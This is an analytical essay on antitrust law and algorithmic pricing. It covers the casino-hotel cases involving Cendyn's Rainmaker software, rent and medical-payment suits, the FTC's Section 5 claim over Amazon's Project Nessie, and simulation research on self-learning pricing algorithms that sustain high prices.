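Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, compare the two complaints in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*. The Las Vegas guests alleged that the hotels all used Cendyn's software, gave it non-public prices and occupancy figures, and accepted its recommendations about as often as the Atlantic City hotels did. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to produce another hotel's recommendations. On those facts, each hotel could have been buying separate advice based on its own records.

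The guests also dropped their hub-and-spoke theory on appeal, leaving only the argument that Cendyn's separate licences with the hotels, taken together, restrained competition. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because the licences did not limit how the hotels competed. Each hotel had bought a product that helped it set prices, and each remained free to ignore the advice. It made no difference that the hotels knew their competitors used the same product.

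The American Antitrust Institute asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the panel had created a new category of agreement that escapes the rule of reason (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*). A licence is an agreement, and since 1918 the Supreme Court has required courts to test whether an agreement restrains trade unreasonably. The institute warned that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree that such software can raise prices.

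The criticism has some force, because the Ninth Circuit ruled without examining how the licences had affected room rates. But many ordinary purchases, including accounting software and market reports, affect a firm's prices. If each such contract counted as a restraint of trade, any supplier with several competing customers could face an expensive inquiry into its effect on the market. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it.

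### Parallel use and parallel prices

The Atlantic City guests sued casino-hotels belonging to Caesars, MGM and Hard Rock. They alleged that Rainmaker continuously received current prices and occupancy from each hotel's own systems. The algorithm allegedly analysed this information "along with" the same kind of data from competitors, and updated each hotel's recommended rates several times a day.

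The trial judge in New Jersey read this as alleging only that the hotels used the same product. She found that the guests had not alleged that Cendyn "pooled or otherwise commingled" the hotels' data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). She concluded that the alleged conspiracy had no rim and dismissed the case in September 2024. The phrase "along with" is ambiguous, since a program could process many hotels' data on the same computer without mixing them. But elsewhere in the complaint, the guests alleged that each hotel's recommendations were based on data from all the hotels, so the Third Circuit had good reason to read the complaint differently.

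Because the guests relied mainly on circumstantial evidence, they had to allege parallel conduct and plus factors. They pointed first to the hotels' use of Rainmaker to set prices, and then to how those prices moved. The hotels objected that they had adopted the software over 14 years, from 2004 to 2018, which hardly suggested coordination. In an earlier case, the same appeals court had refused to treat lenders' decisions about a customer's credit as parallel when the decisions were spread over many months and some lenders had increased the credit.

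The Third Circuit answered that the guests did not claim the conspiracy began when the hotels signed up. The relevant conduct was the hotels' continued use of the software from June 2018, by which time all of them had it. The court added that software which adapts to new data may only become useful for collusion once enough competitors are feeding it data, so the date a hotel bought the program might be poor evidence of when it joined a conspiracy. This is reasonable, but if a hotel had used Rainmaker innocently for ten years, the guests will later have to show what turned that use into participation in a common plan.

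### The 90 per cent acceptance rate

The guests alleged that the hotels charged the recommended rate 90 per cent of the time, a figure taken from Cendyn's description of its clients, including the defendants. The software uploaded its recommendations directly into a hotel's booking system, so the hotel had to act only if it wanted a different rate.

Everyone accepted that the hotels had the final say over their prices, but the guests said Cendyn made it difficult to use that power. A hotel needed a special override, which only selected staff could use and which Cendyn reserved for times of "need and extreme circumstances". Cendyn also scored each hotel on how often it overrode a recommendation.

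The hotels argued that they had not delegated their pricing to Cendyn because they were free to reject its recommendations. The Third Circuit replied that firms fix prices when they agree on them, even if they do not always keep to the agreement. Trod and GB eye likewise still had a cartel in the weeks when each firm's software was undercutting the other's prices. The judges accepted that a claim might fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations, but thought that 90 per cent compliance supported an inference of agreement.

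A high acceptance rate is weak evidence on its own and cannot show that the hotels had a common plan. A hotel would also accept most recommendations from an excellent program that used only that hotel's records. If the recommendations do reflect a common plan, the rate shows how closely the hotels followed it.

### Higher rates and emptier hotels

The guests alleged that the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. They argued that some of the hotels should have cut their rates to fill the empty rooms, especially because a casino also makes money from its guests' gambling.

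A casino can give a hotel a reason to cut its room rates, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hotel rents 800 rooms a night at $150, and could rent 900 at $130 if its rivals kept their rates unchanged. The cut would reduce its room revenue from $120,000 to $117,000, so an ordinary hotel would not make it. If each occupied room also brings in $60 from gambling, the cut would raise total revenue from $168,000 to $171,000, so a casino-hotel should make it.

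Suppose the rivals match the cut, and the hotel rents only 820 rooms at $130. Its total revenue falls to $155,800, well below what it earned before. A manager who expects this response will keep the rate at $150 without any agreement. That would be tacit collusion, which Section 1 does not cover.

The Third Circuit had warned in earlier cases that a motive to collude and conduct against a firm's own interest may show only that a market has few sellers who watch each other. It thought this case was different because a casino has a strong incentive to fill its rooms, and wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' behaviour.

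That is too strong, because the example shows one other explanation, and inflation is another for the later figures. American consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent between 2019 and 2022, more than half of the increase in room rates. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern, since its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. The court also cited official figures showing that casinos' share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72 per cent in 2017 to 55 per cent in 2019, while rooms' share grew from 11 to 19 per cent. If rooms had become a more important source of income, the hotels had less reason to sell them cheaply to attract gamblers.

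The court had to decide only whether the guests' explanation was plausible, and none of this makes it implausible. As a result, though, their case depends mostly on the allegations about data and knowledge.

### What each hotel allegedly knew

The guests alleged that each hotel understood that its recommendations drew on the others' real-time confidential data, and knew that the others understood this too. This shared knowledge could supply the missing rim, the agreement among the hotels. A hotel that believes it alone has access to its competitors' data has an advantage over them, but if all the hotels know they are following recommendations built from everyone's data, each has a reason to expect that the others will not undercut it.

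The guests alleged that Cendyn encouraged this expectation. They said it conveyed to the hotels that if all of them adopted the platform, they would benefit from one another's data and could charge much higher prices than they could separately. This resembles *Interstate Circuit*, in which the cinema operator's letter named all eight film distributors, so each knew that the others had received the same proposal. A former Cendyn vice president had also publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the company allegedly led discussions among hotel executives about avoiding price wars. The guests also cited trade publications and industry events from which the hotels could have learned who else used Cendyn.

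The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in *Eturas*, a Lithuanian case where the authority had to prove that each travel agency knew about the announcement before a court could treat that agency as a participant. But that case had already reached the stage of fines. To win, the Atlantic City guests will also have to prove what the hotels knew, and a hotel's revenue manager may testify that nobody explained where the recommendations came from.

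The Third Circuit treated the exchange of data as possible evidence of price-fixing, not as price-fixing in itself. It saw ordinary business reasons for a hotel to use dynamic pricing software, but said there was rarely a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from sensitive data in the way the guests described.

### Pleading a case about secret software

The trial judge had wanted the guests to say more precisely how the algorithm passed information from one hotel to another. Only Cendyn knew this in detail, and the guests could not make it disclose its code until their complaint had survived the motion to dismiss. The Third Circuit held that the judge had in effect asked them to explain proprietary software without the discovery they needed to understand it. It was enough that they had alleged what went into the program, what came out and how the hotels used it.

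If the court had ruled otherwise, a vendor could have avoided many lawsuits by keeping its methods secret. A hotel guest can see a room rate but cannot tell whether it reflects a rival's unsold rooms. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several trial courts had already dismissed claims based on pricing software.

The ruling may also encourage weak claims. Discovery in an antitrust case can take years and cost millions of dollars, so a defendant may settle even a weak claim to avoid it. A plaintiff who knows little about a program might now allege that it combines competitors' data and hope to find out later whether it does. Judges can limit the burden by restricting the first round of discovery to the source code and the data that feed it, since learning whether the program combines competitors' data might end the case.

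### "A guy named Bob"

The Third Circuit explained why software should not change the result using a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. In a 2017 speech, she imagined "a guy named Bob" who collects confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tells them all what to charge. If Bob may not do this, she said, an algorithm probably may not either. The judges wrote that the guests' claim was plausible with Rainmaker as the alleged hub in place of Bob.

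Ohlhausen's comparison of pricing software to a consultant named Bob is helpful because it separates the service from the technology. A consultant who advises five hotels may be doing honest work for each of them. The problem arises when he uses what one hotel told him in confidence to advise the next, and all five know that he does. Her example assumes both confidential information and a common adviser, so it does not help with a consultant who reads only public prices.

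The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formula in Excel, or retailers by buying the same market survey. The Third Circuit took the concern seriously but said that these questions left out the most important allegations. Each petrol station would run its own spreadsheet, whereas the hotels allegedly sent confidential data to a single hub, which returned prices that took effect automatically. Each hotel was also allegedly confident that the others would not undercut it.

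The judges did not say which of these features was essential. Suppose the petrol stations all subscribe to one online service that reads the prices on their signs and sets new ones automatically. They would have a common decision-maker and perhaps the same confidence about their rivals, but they would not have shared any confidential information. The ruling does not settle whether their customers could sue.

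### Do the two courts disagree?

Goerlich and colleagues identify the alleged use of competitors' data as the most meaningful difference between the cases. They also mention that the Atlantic City guests emphasized the override and the scores.

| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels gave Cendyn confidential data | Alleged | Alleged |
| Hotels accepted most recommendations | Alleged | Alleged |
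| One hotel's confidential data influenced another's recommendations | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Hub-and-spoke conspiracy | Dropped on appeal | Main theory |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case goes back to the trial court |

The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that its analysis might change if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. The two rulings are therefore compatible on their stated reasons. They would conflict directly if the Ninth Circuit had dismissed a complaint that alleged pooled data and a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, or if the Third Circuit had allowed one that alleged only the use of the same program. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* supports this narrower reading by describing the Atlantic City ruling as the first appeals decision to address directly what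 a plaintiff must allege in a hub-and-spoke case about pricing algorithms.

The Ninth Circuit saw the software mainly as a product that hotels had bought, while the Third Circuit discussed at length how AI could help competitors coordinate without talking. A company that uses shared software may therefore be more likely to face a long lawsuit in New Jersey than in Nevada.

The opposite results are also odd, since both cases involve the same vendor and product. If Rainmaker works the same way in both cities, it uses competitors' confidential data in both or in neither. So the Las Vegas hotels may have won because the guests' lawyers failed to allege something true, or the Atlantic City hotels may have to spend years disproving a false allegation.

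Goerlich and colleagues expected the Atlantic City hotels to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. They thought the justices might take the case because the facts were similar and pricing software was spreading, but might decline it because the complaints differed and no evidence had been developed. The Court also often waits for more appeals courts to consider a question.

### Pooled data in other cases

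A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* observes that rulings increasingly depend on how the software allegedly forms its recommendations, and that whether it pools sensitive data is a significant factor. Lawsuits over rents and medical bills suggest that pooling is a useful way to distinguish cases, but also that an allegation of pooling may turn out to be wrong.

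Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, sells software that helps landlords set rents. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, tenants alleged in a federal court in Seattle that landlords had given Yardi confidential data in return for recommendations based on their competitors' data. In December 2024, the judge refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that Yardi had invited landlords to act together and that they could have accepted the invitation by buying and using the product, and he treated the alleged agreement as illegal per se. In a separate case under state law, *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California court ruled for Yardi in 2025 without a trial. The source code was available for examination by then, and the court found that the software did not use one landlord's confidential data to recommend another's rent.

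The California ruling did not bind the federal court, but it shows that examining the program can settle the question. Cendyn might win in the same way, or its code might confirm what the Atlantic City guests suspect. California has since made it easier to bring such complaints under its own law, so more vendors there may have to disclose their code before they can end a case.

Source code may be less conclusive for a program that relies on a trained model. The code might show that the program reads only one landlord's records when it recommends a rent, even though the vendor trained the model on other landlords' records too. An examiner would therefore also need the training data. The Third Circuit did not have to consider this problem, because the guests alleged that Rainmaker used current data from competing hotels. The RealPage settlement takes one possible approach, which is to allow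 some training on old data.

The case against MultiPlan concerns alleged collusion among buyers instead of sellers. MultiPlan helps health insurers decide how much to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. Providers alleged that competing insurers sent it confidential claims data and used its recommendations to hold payments down. In June 2025 a federal judge in Chicago allowed the main antitrust claims to proceed. The ruling is consistent with a distinction based on whether software pools competitors' confidential data. It doesn't establish that pooling was decisive, because the providers also alleged that MultiPlan had told insurers about their competitors' use of its tools. The ruling also shows that the same reasoning can apply when buyers collude to keep prices too low.

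The US Justice Department has supported the plaintiffs in several of these cases under both President Biden and President Trump. As Goerlich and colleagues point out, it has consistently maintained that price-fixing through an algorithm can be illegal per se. Under Biden, it filed a statement in the Atlantic City case in the trial court, and later a brief in the *Gibson* appeal. It argued in the Atlantic City statement that competitors can reach an agreement without communicating directly, and that a recommendation can be part of a price-fixing scheme even if nobody has to follow it. A cartel that agrees on list prices is still a cartel if its members sometimes give discounts. The Third Circuit accepted much the same argument about overrides.

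In the MultiPlan case, the Department repeated under the Trump administration that competitors can violate Section 1 by jointly using a common pricing algorithm or by exchanging information through one. The first theory could apply to competitors who knowingly agree to let one program set their prices using only public data. Neither appeals court has ruled on such an agreement.

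## The Federal Trade Commission and Amazon's Project Nessie

Between 2014 and 2019, Amazon used a program called Project Nessie to raise prices in its online shop. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Amazon predicted which competitors would copy a price increase and raised its prices where it expected them to do so. The competitors may never have known that the program existed. The FTC does not allege that they and Amazon gave data to a common vendor. The landlords and hotels in the American lawsuits all did, and the plaintiffs argued that this helped to prove an agreement.

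The FTC's claim over Project Nessie is the closest any American authority has come to challenging tacit collusion by software. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover tacit collusion, so the FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. The claim is a small part of a lawsuit that the FTC and a group of states filed in September 2023, which mainly accuses Amazon of illegally maintaining two monopolies.

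### Section 5 and the *Ethyl* case

When Congress passed the FTC Act in 1914, it left "unfair methods of competition" undefined because it expected firms to keep inventing new ones. Courts have held that Section 5, which bans these methods, covers violations of the Sherman Act, conduct that comes close to a violation, and conduct contrary to the Act's spirit. Only the FTC can enforce this ban. A firm that breaks it faces an order to stop, but not the prison terms or triple damages that can follow a Sherman Act violation.

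The FTC tested the limits of this power in a case against four makers of lead additives for petrol. Two of them, Du Pont and Ethyl, had about 72 per cent of the market in 1974. The companies quoted prices that included delivery and gave customers advance notice of price increases. Du Pont and Ethyl also promised that no customer would pay more than another. Such a promise discourages discounts because a seller who offers one customer a lower price must offer it to all.

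The FTC found that the combination made rivals' prices easier to predict and so helped to keep them high. It did not allege an agreement. Pertschuk (1983), writing for the FTC in *Opinion of the Commission*, distinguished this theory from a Section 1 case, in which the government would have had to prove an agreement.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, overturned the order in 1984. Ethyl had introduced all these practices when it was the only producer and so had no competitors to coordinate with. The companies had ordinary reasons for them, such as customer demand, and the smallest producer gave discounts on more than 80 per cent of its sales. The judges also complained that the FTC could not say when the practices had become unlawful, leaving companies unsure what was allowed.

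Under the court's test, if there is not even a tacit agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressiveness, such as evidence that the company had an anticompetitive intent or purpose, or that it had no independent legitimate business reason for its conduct. The additive makers had legitimate reasons, and the FTC had not proven that their purpose was anticompetitive. The FTC says Amazon's purpose was to make other retailers raise their prices.

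### How Nessie chose which prices to raise

Amazon hosts outside sellers and also sells many products itself. According to the FTC's *Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Amazon normally set prices for its own products by tracking prices across the internet and copying both cuts and increases, but it never undercut anyone. The FTC argues that this taught competitors that a lower price would not win them customers from Amazon.

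A policy of only following other sellers' prices does not raise prices unless another seller raises its price first. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) describes how Amazon began testing, in the early 2010s, whether other shops' pricing algorithms were following its prices. Amazon found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". It then built Nessie to predict how likely the shop with the lowest price for a product was to follow an increase. Amazon raised prices where the other shop was most likely to follow, and kept the higher price if it did.

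Other shops often took a while to match Amazon's price increases, so Amazon was sometimes more expensive. It allegedly considered this worthwhile if they followed at least 20 per cent of the time. If a competitor such as Target did not follow, Nessie automatically restored the old price, according to TechSpot, citing the Wall Street Journal.

### Why the price increases could pay

A company can profit from this without contacting anyone. In an example with invented numbers, Amazon and one rival sell the same toy, which costs each of them $16.

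| Prices | Amazon's weekly sales | Amazon's weekly profit | Rival's weekly sales | Rival's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | 100 | $400 | 100 | $400 |
| Amazon charges $21, rival charges $20 | 60 | $300 | 130 | $520 |
| Both charge $21 | 90 | $450 | 90 | $450 |

In a simple example, Amazon and a rival both start at $20. Amazon raises its price to $21 and waits a week, which costs it $100. If the rival then follows and the new price lasts ten more weeks, Amazon gains $500 and comes out $400 ahead. If the rival stays at $20, Amazon goes back to $20 and loses only the $100. With these numbers, Amazon breaks even if the rival follows one time in five, because one gain of $400 offsets four losses of $100.

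The rival earns most when it stays at $20 while Amazon charges $21. But if Amazon will soon return to $20 unless the rival follows, the rival must choose between $400 a week at the old price and $450 at the new one. It also has little to gain from following and then undercutting, since Amazon would quickly match the cut. If the rival's software copies Amazon's price, it will follow the increase without anyone at the company weighing these options.

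Predicting which price increases a rival will follow makes the strategy much more profitable. Suppose Amazon sells ten such toys and the rival would follow an increase on only one of them. Raising all ten prices would lose Amazon $500, but raising only that toy's price would earn it $400.

In the example, when both shops charge $21, Amazon's weekly revenue from the toy falls from $2,000 to $1,890 but its profit rises. The FTC alleges the same pattern for 2015. The customers who still buy the toy pay a total of $180 more a week, over three times Amazon's extra profit, because half of them buy from the rival.

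### The alleged gain and Amazon's explanation

According to the FTC, Amazon calculated that Nessie had brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 to 2018, after $363 million in 2015. In April 2018 alone, customers spent almost $194 million on more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie. The profit figures exclude whatever customers overpaid at other shops. They also do not show how much of the profit depended on competitors raising their prices too, since Amazon may have been able to sell some products for more regardless.

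Amazon gives a different account. In a statement published by GeekWire, its spokesperson Tim Doyle said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from making some prices unsustainably low. He said Amazon had tried it on a limited range of products for a few years, then abandoned it because it had not worked as intended.

Unsustainably low prices are a plausible problem for a company that copies other shops' prices. If two programs each try to match the other, a mistaken discount can drag both prices down, just as two booksellers' programs drove the price of a biology textbook in the other direction, up to $23 million. But the FTC alleges that Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit. In 2017 Amazon allegedly expanded its use of Nessie to help close a $450 million gap in its projected operating profit. If the FTC proves these allegations, it will be hard to describe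 Nessie as only a safeguard against unsustainable prices.

The FTC also points out that Amazon usually switched Nessie off for the winter holidays and for Prime Day, its annual sale, because of "increased media focus and customer traffic". After the 2016 holidays, Amazon ran Nessie on twice as many products as before to make up for the lost profit. The reference to the media supports the FTC's claim that Amazon did not want customers to notice Nessie, though Amazon may have had good reasons to keep prices low in its busiest weeks.

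### The ruling of September 2024

Amazon asked the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, in Seattle, to dismiss the case. Judge John Chun's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) allowed the Nessie claim to continue.

Amazon argued that a federal court could not find otherwise lawful conduct unfair unless the FTC had first considered the question in its own administrative proceedings. In its reply brief, Amazon (2024) added that Congress had given courts "no administrable standards" for such decisions. Chun answered that earlier cases supplied a standard and that the FTC was not asking him to invent one.

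Amazon also said the claim came too late. It had stopped using Nessie in 2019, and the FTC can seek an injunction only against a violation that is happening or about to happen. Chun held that it was enough if the conduct was likely to recur. Amazon had allegedly turned Nessie on and off at least eight times, and in January 2022 a senior executive had asked about turning on "our old friend" again.

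On the main issue, both sides relied on *Ethyl*. Chun found that the FTC had adequately alleged an anticompetitive purpose. He cited Amazon's early experiments, its decision to focus on products where competitors were matching its prices, and the allegation that this reduced the chance that shoppers would find a lower price elsewhere.

Chun discusses anticompetitive purpose only briefly and leaves a difficult question for the trial. A petrol station that raises its price first also expects the others to follow, and hopes that drivers won't find cheaper petrol nearby. If that expectation counts as an anticompetitive purpose, Section 5 could cover a lot of ordinary price leadership.

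The law firm BCLP called this the first standalone Section 5 claim, one that does not depend on a violation of another antitrust law, to be upheld in federal court in over 40 years. But the FTC's own brief cites a 1994 case in which a court let such a claim go to trial. Chun decided only that the FTC's allegations were sufficient for the claim to proceed, not whether they were true.

### Is predicting competitors' reactions unfair?

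Amazon's strongest objection is that every sensible business thinks about how its competitors will respond. Amazon set its own prices, and the other shops independently decided whether to copy them. Nessie systematically estimated the reactions that Breyer doubted a judge could order a company to ignore. Amazon also says the FTC's claims contradict each other. JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC's Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains* reports Amazon's complaint that the FTC attacks it for matching low prices "too often" in one part of the case and not "often enough" in another.

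The FTC can answer the second point fairly easily. In its account, Amazon discouraged other shops from cutting prices by matching their discounts, then used Nessie to lead them to higher prices. These practices correspond to two of the problems firms must solve to collude, which are deterring cheating and moving to a high price together.

The FTC answered the broader objection by arguing that Section 5 reaches further than the Sherman Act, so cases about whether firms had agreed do not settle whether Amazon violated it. It cited research by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showing that pricing algorithms can produce prices above competitive levels without collusion. It also stressed that Amazon had designed Nessie expressly to raise prices on its own site and elsewhere.

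The FTC can reasonably limit its claim by focusing on Nessie's design. A manager who sets a price considers costs, demand and competitors together, but the FTC alleges that Nessie's only purpose was to select products on which another retailer was likely to follow a price increase. A court could forbid Amazon to select products this way and still leave it free to set its prices. Such an order would resemble the old ban on basing-point pricing.

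Such an order would be much less useful against a program without a separate prediction step. If Amazon replaced Nessie with a system that learned from past sales how to maximize profit over a year, the new system might raise the same prices simply because similar increases had been profitable before. The FTC would have no single feature to ban, and perhaps no internal documents describing a plan to move competitors' prices.

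The claim also depends on one company having led the price increases. The FTC accuses Amazon of manipulating other shops' algorithms but does not accuse those shops, although they may have profited too. If several companies' programs had gradually learned to follow each other's price increases, it would be hard to say which company had used an unfair method. In such a case, the CMA can at least investigate the whole market and order changes without proving that anyone broke the law.

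An appeal could narrow Section 5 again. Appeals from the Seattle court go to the Ninth Circuit. In *Boise Cascade* (1980), that court overturned an FTC order over a freight charge that plywood makers had all adopted, because the FTC had not proved an effect on prices. The FTC reads the decision as accepting that Section 5 can cover such practices if they do raise prices. The judges in *Ethyl* found the decision ambiguous, because the Ninth Circuit had also written that it was looking for "at least tacit agreement". Amazon's profit estimates could help the FTC prove an effect on prices, but they would not show any agreement.

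### The case in December 2026

Amazon later asked for judgment based on the written claims alone. Courthouse News reported that Chun refused and also denied Amazon's request to appeal the question before trial.

The trial date has moved twice, from October 2026 to February 2027 and then to 29 March 2027, the date given in MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Chun will decide the case without a jury. This trial will cover only whether Amazon broke the law. If he finds that it did, he will deal with remedies later.

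The date may move again. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, the two sides disagreed in October 2026 about whether to keep it, after a California judge called the January start of a separate trial against Amazon unrealistic. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reported that both sides filed motions on 16 October that could narrow the claims and evidence, and responded to each other's motions on 25 November. Their replies are due on 23 December.

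### The FTC's policy statements

Most of what the FTC has said about pricing algorithms concerns agreements and shared data. In March 2024 it published a statement titled "Price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing". The agency warned that companies may not use an algorithm to do what would be illegal if a person did it, and that competitors who agree to use the same pricing algorithm can break the law even if they sometimes depart from its recommendations. It also joined the Justice Department's briefs in the Yardi and Atlantic City cases.

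The FTC had already withdrawn a safe harbour for exchanges of information. In the 1990s, it and the Justice Department had said they would not normally challenge surveys of prices or costs among health care providers that met three conditions. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of the figure. Firms in other industries relied on these conditions too. The Department withdrew the safe harbour in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. Firms could no longer assume that sharing old, combined data was safe, though the withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal.

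In July 2024 the FTC, the Justice Department, the CMA and the European Commission issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. It dealt mainly with large companies' control over chips, data and other things that AI developers need. The authorities also warned that algorithms could let competitors share sensitive information, fix prices or collude in other ways. The statement created no new rules or powers.

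Section 5 has been more controversial. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC removed an earlier restriction on how it would use the law and promised to enforce it fully. The FTC under President Trump has continued the Amazon case but abandoned its predecessor's attempt to write general competition rules, according to Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He urged it to revoke the 2022 statement next. In April 2026, the Chamber's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) still criticised the statement and proposed a new approach. Revoking the statement would probably not affect the Nessie claim because, as Chun noted, neither side had asked him to rely on the FTC's policy statements.

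## German petrol stations and self-learning pricing algorithms

The FTC's case over Project Nessie relies on internal documents about Amazon's plan to lead other shops to higher prices. A self-learning pricing algorithm might raise prices in the same way without anyone planning it. In simulations, such algorithms have learned to keep prices high without communicating, and a study of German petrol stations suggests that this may also happen in real markets. No competition authority has punished a firm for this. Since 2023, Germany has had a power to intervene in markets without an agreement or any other infringement, but the first attempt to use it, on fuel wholesalers, has stalled in court.

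### Two programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two pricing programs. In each period, both programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, and each remembers only the two prices from the previous period. A unit costs 1 to make. If each program chose the most profitable price given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.9. The programs start without this information and are not instructed to cooperate.

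They use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices it might have just seen and a column for every price it could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. A cell holds an estimate of the total profit from charging that price now and choosing well afterwards. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

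new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ was 0.95. Suppose a cell holds an estimate of 6.00, the program earns 0.30, and the best estimate in its new row is 6.20. The latest experience is worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.19, or about 6.03. If a price cut earns a good profit today but starts a price war, its estimate will fall over many updates.

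The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries a random price to learn the result, and it does so less often over time. Calvano and colleagues considered a pair of programs settled when neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. In the middle of the range of settings they tried, settling took 850,000 periods on average.

They measured the result by the profit gain:

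Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain, Δ, is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. For example, if firms earn 10 each when they compete and 15 each at the monopoly price, an average profit of 14.25 is a profit gain of 85 per cent. The average gain in the main experiment was 85 per cent, and it ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across the other settings. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

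### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly trained program might not have learned that cutting its price would raise its profit. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' behavior had stabilized, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and observed how the other responded.

The other program cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, it cut to about 1.54, almost regardless of how large the forced cut had been. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

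This is more forgiving than grim trigger, which the programs never learned. Forgiveness suits programs that still experiment, because one of them will sooner or later cut its price by chance. Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where punishment could not work. With a δ of 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16 per cent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from limiting the programs to 15 prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned little extra profit.

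### Too slow, too similar, too simple?

Trod's software on Amazon adjusted prices every 15 minutes. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take about 24 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, finds that Q-learning algorithms can learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated this. In their simulations, profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it. But a program trained with one rival may not coordinate with another. When they paired settled programs that had not trained together, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Less than a tenth of 24 years could still mean a year or two, so this reply is stronger for markets where prices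 change much faster, or for algorithms that learn more efficiently than Q-learning.

*Artificial Collusion* also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to the same algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested several learning algorithms against each other and found that this matters a good deal. In markets with two sellers, prices rose above the competitive level only when both used the same UCB algorithm, a type that favours options it has not yet tried enough to judge. Pairs of different algorithms nearly always competed. This is reassuring if real competitors use different software, but many of them may buy from the same vendor.

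The simulated market was also very simple. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the profit gain fell to between 70 and 80 per cent. When a competitor entered and left at random, it fell below 60 per cent and many price cuts became profitable. They tested each complication separately, but a real market has several at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, the same four economists studied programs that could not monitor each other perfectly. The programs still learned to collude, given enough time. A dip in demand sometimes led them to start a price war, a mistake that has broken up human cartels, but the price wars faded and high prices returned.

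### High prices without punishment

In newer theory, prices can rise even if no program punishes price cuts. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model firms that change their prices at different speeds. In an invented example, two shops have no costs, and each sells 60 units, minus twice its own price in dollars, plus the other shop's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $20 and earn $800. Suppose instead that one shop sets its price in the morning, and the other uses a program that then sets the most profitable price in response. The slower shop knows that if it charges more, the program will charge more too. It charges about $21.40 and the program about $20.40, and they earn about $804 and $829. Both shops earn more, although the program only maximizes its owner's profit for that day.

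Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes more recent work on simple algorithms by computer scientists including Natalie Collina and Aaron Roth. They studied a seller whose pricing program has a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that in the long run it earns at least about as much as any one fixed price would have. They proved that if a second seller then chooses a profitable way to price against this program, prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller's prices don't respond to what the program does.

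Suppose each customer will pay up to $10 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, neither of which has any costs. Competition would push the price close to zero. But suppose one seller uses a self-learning pricing program, and the other tosses a coin every period to decide whether to charge $10 or $4. The program can charge $3.99 and always make the sale, or charge $9.99, make the sale half the time and earn about $5 per customer on average. It learns to charge $9.99. The second seller makes the other half of the sales at $4, earning an average of $2 per customer, and customers pay about $7 on average. Prices stay high without any threat of retaliation, because the second seller sets its prices at random.

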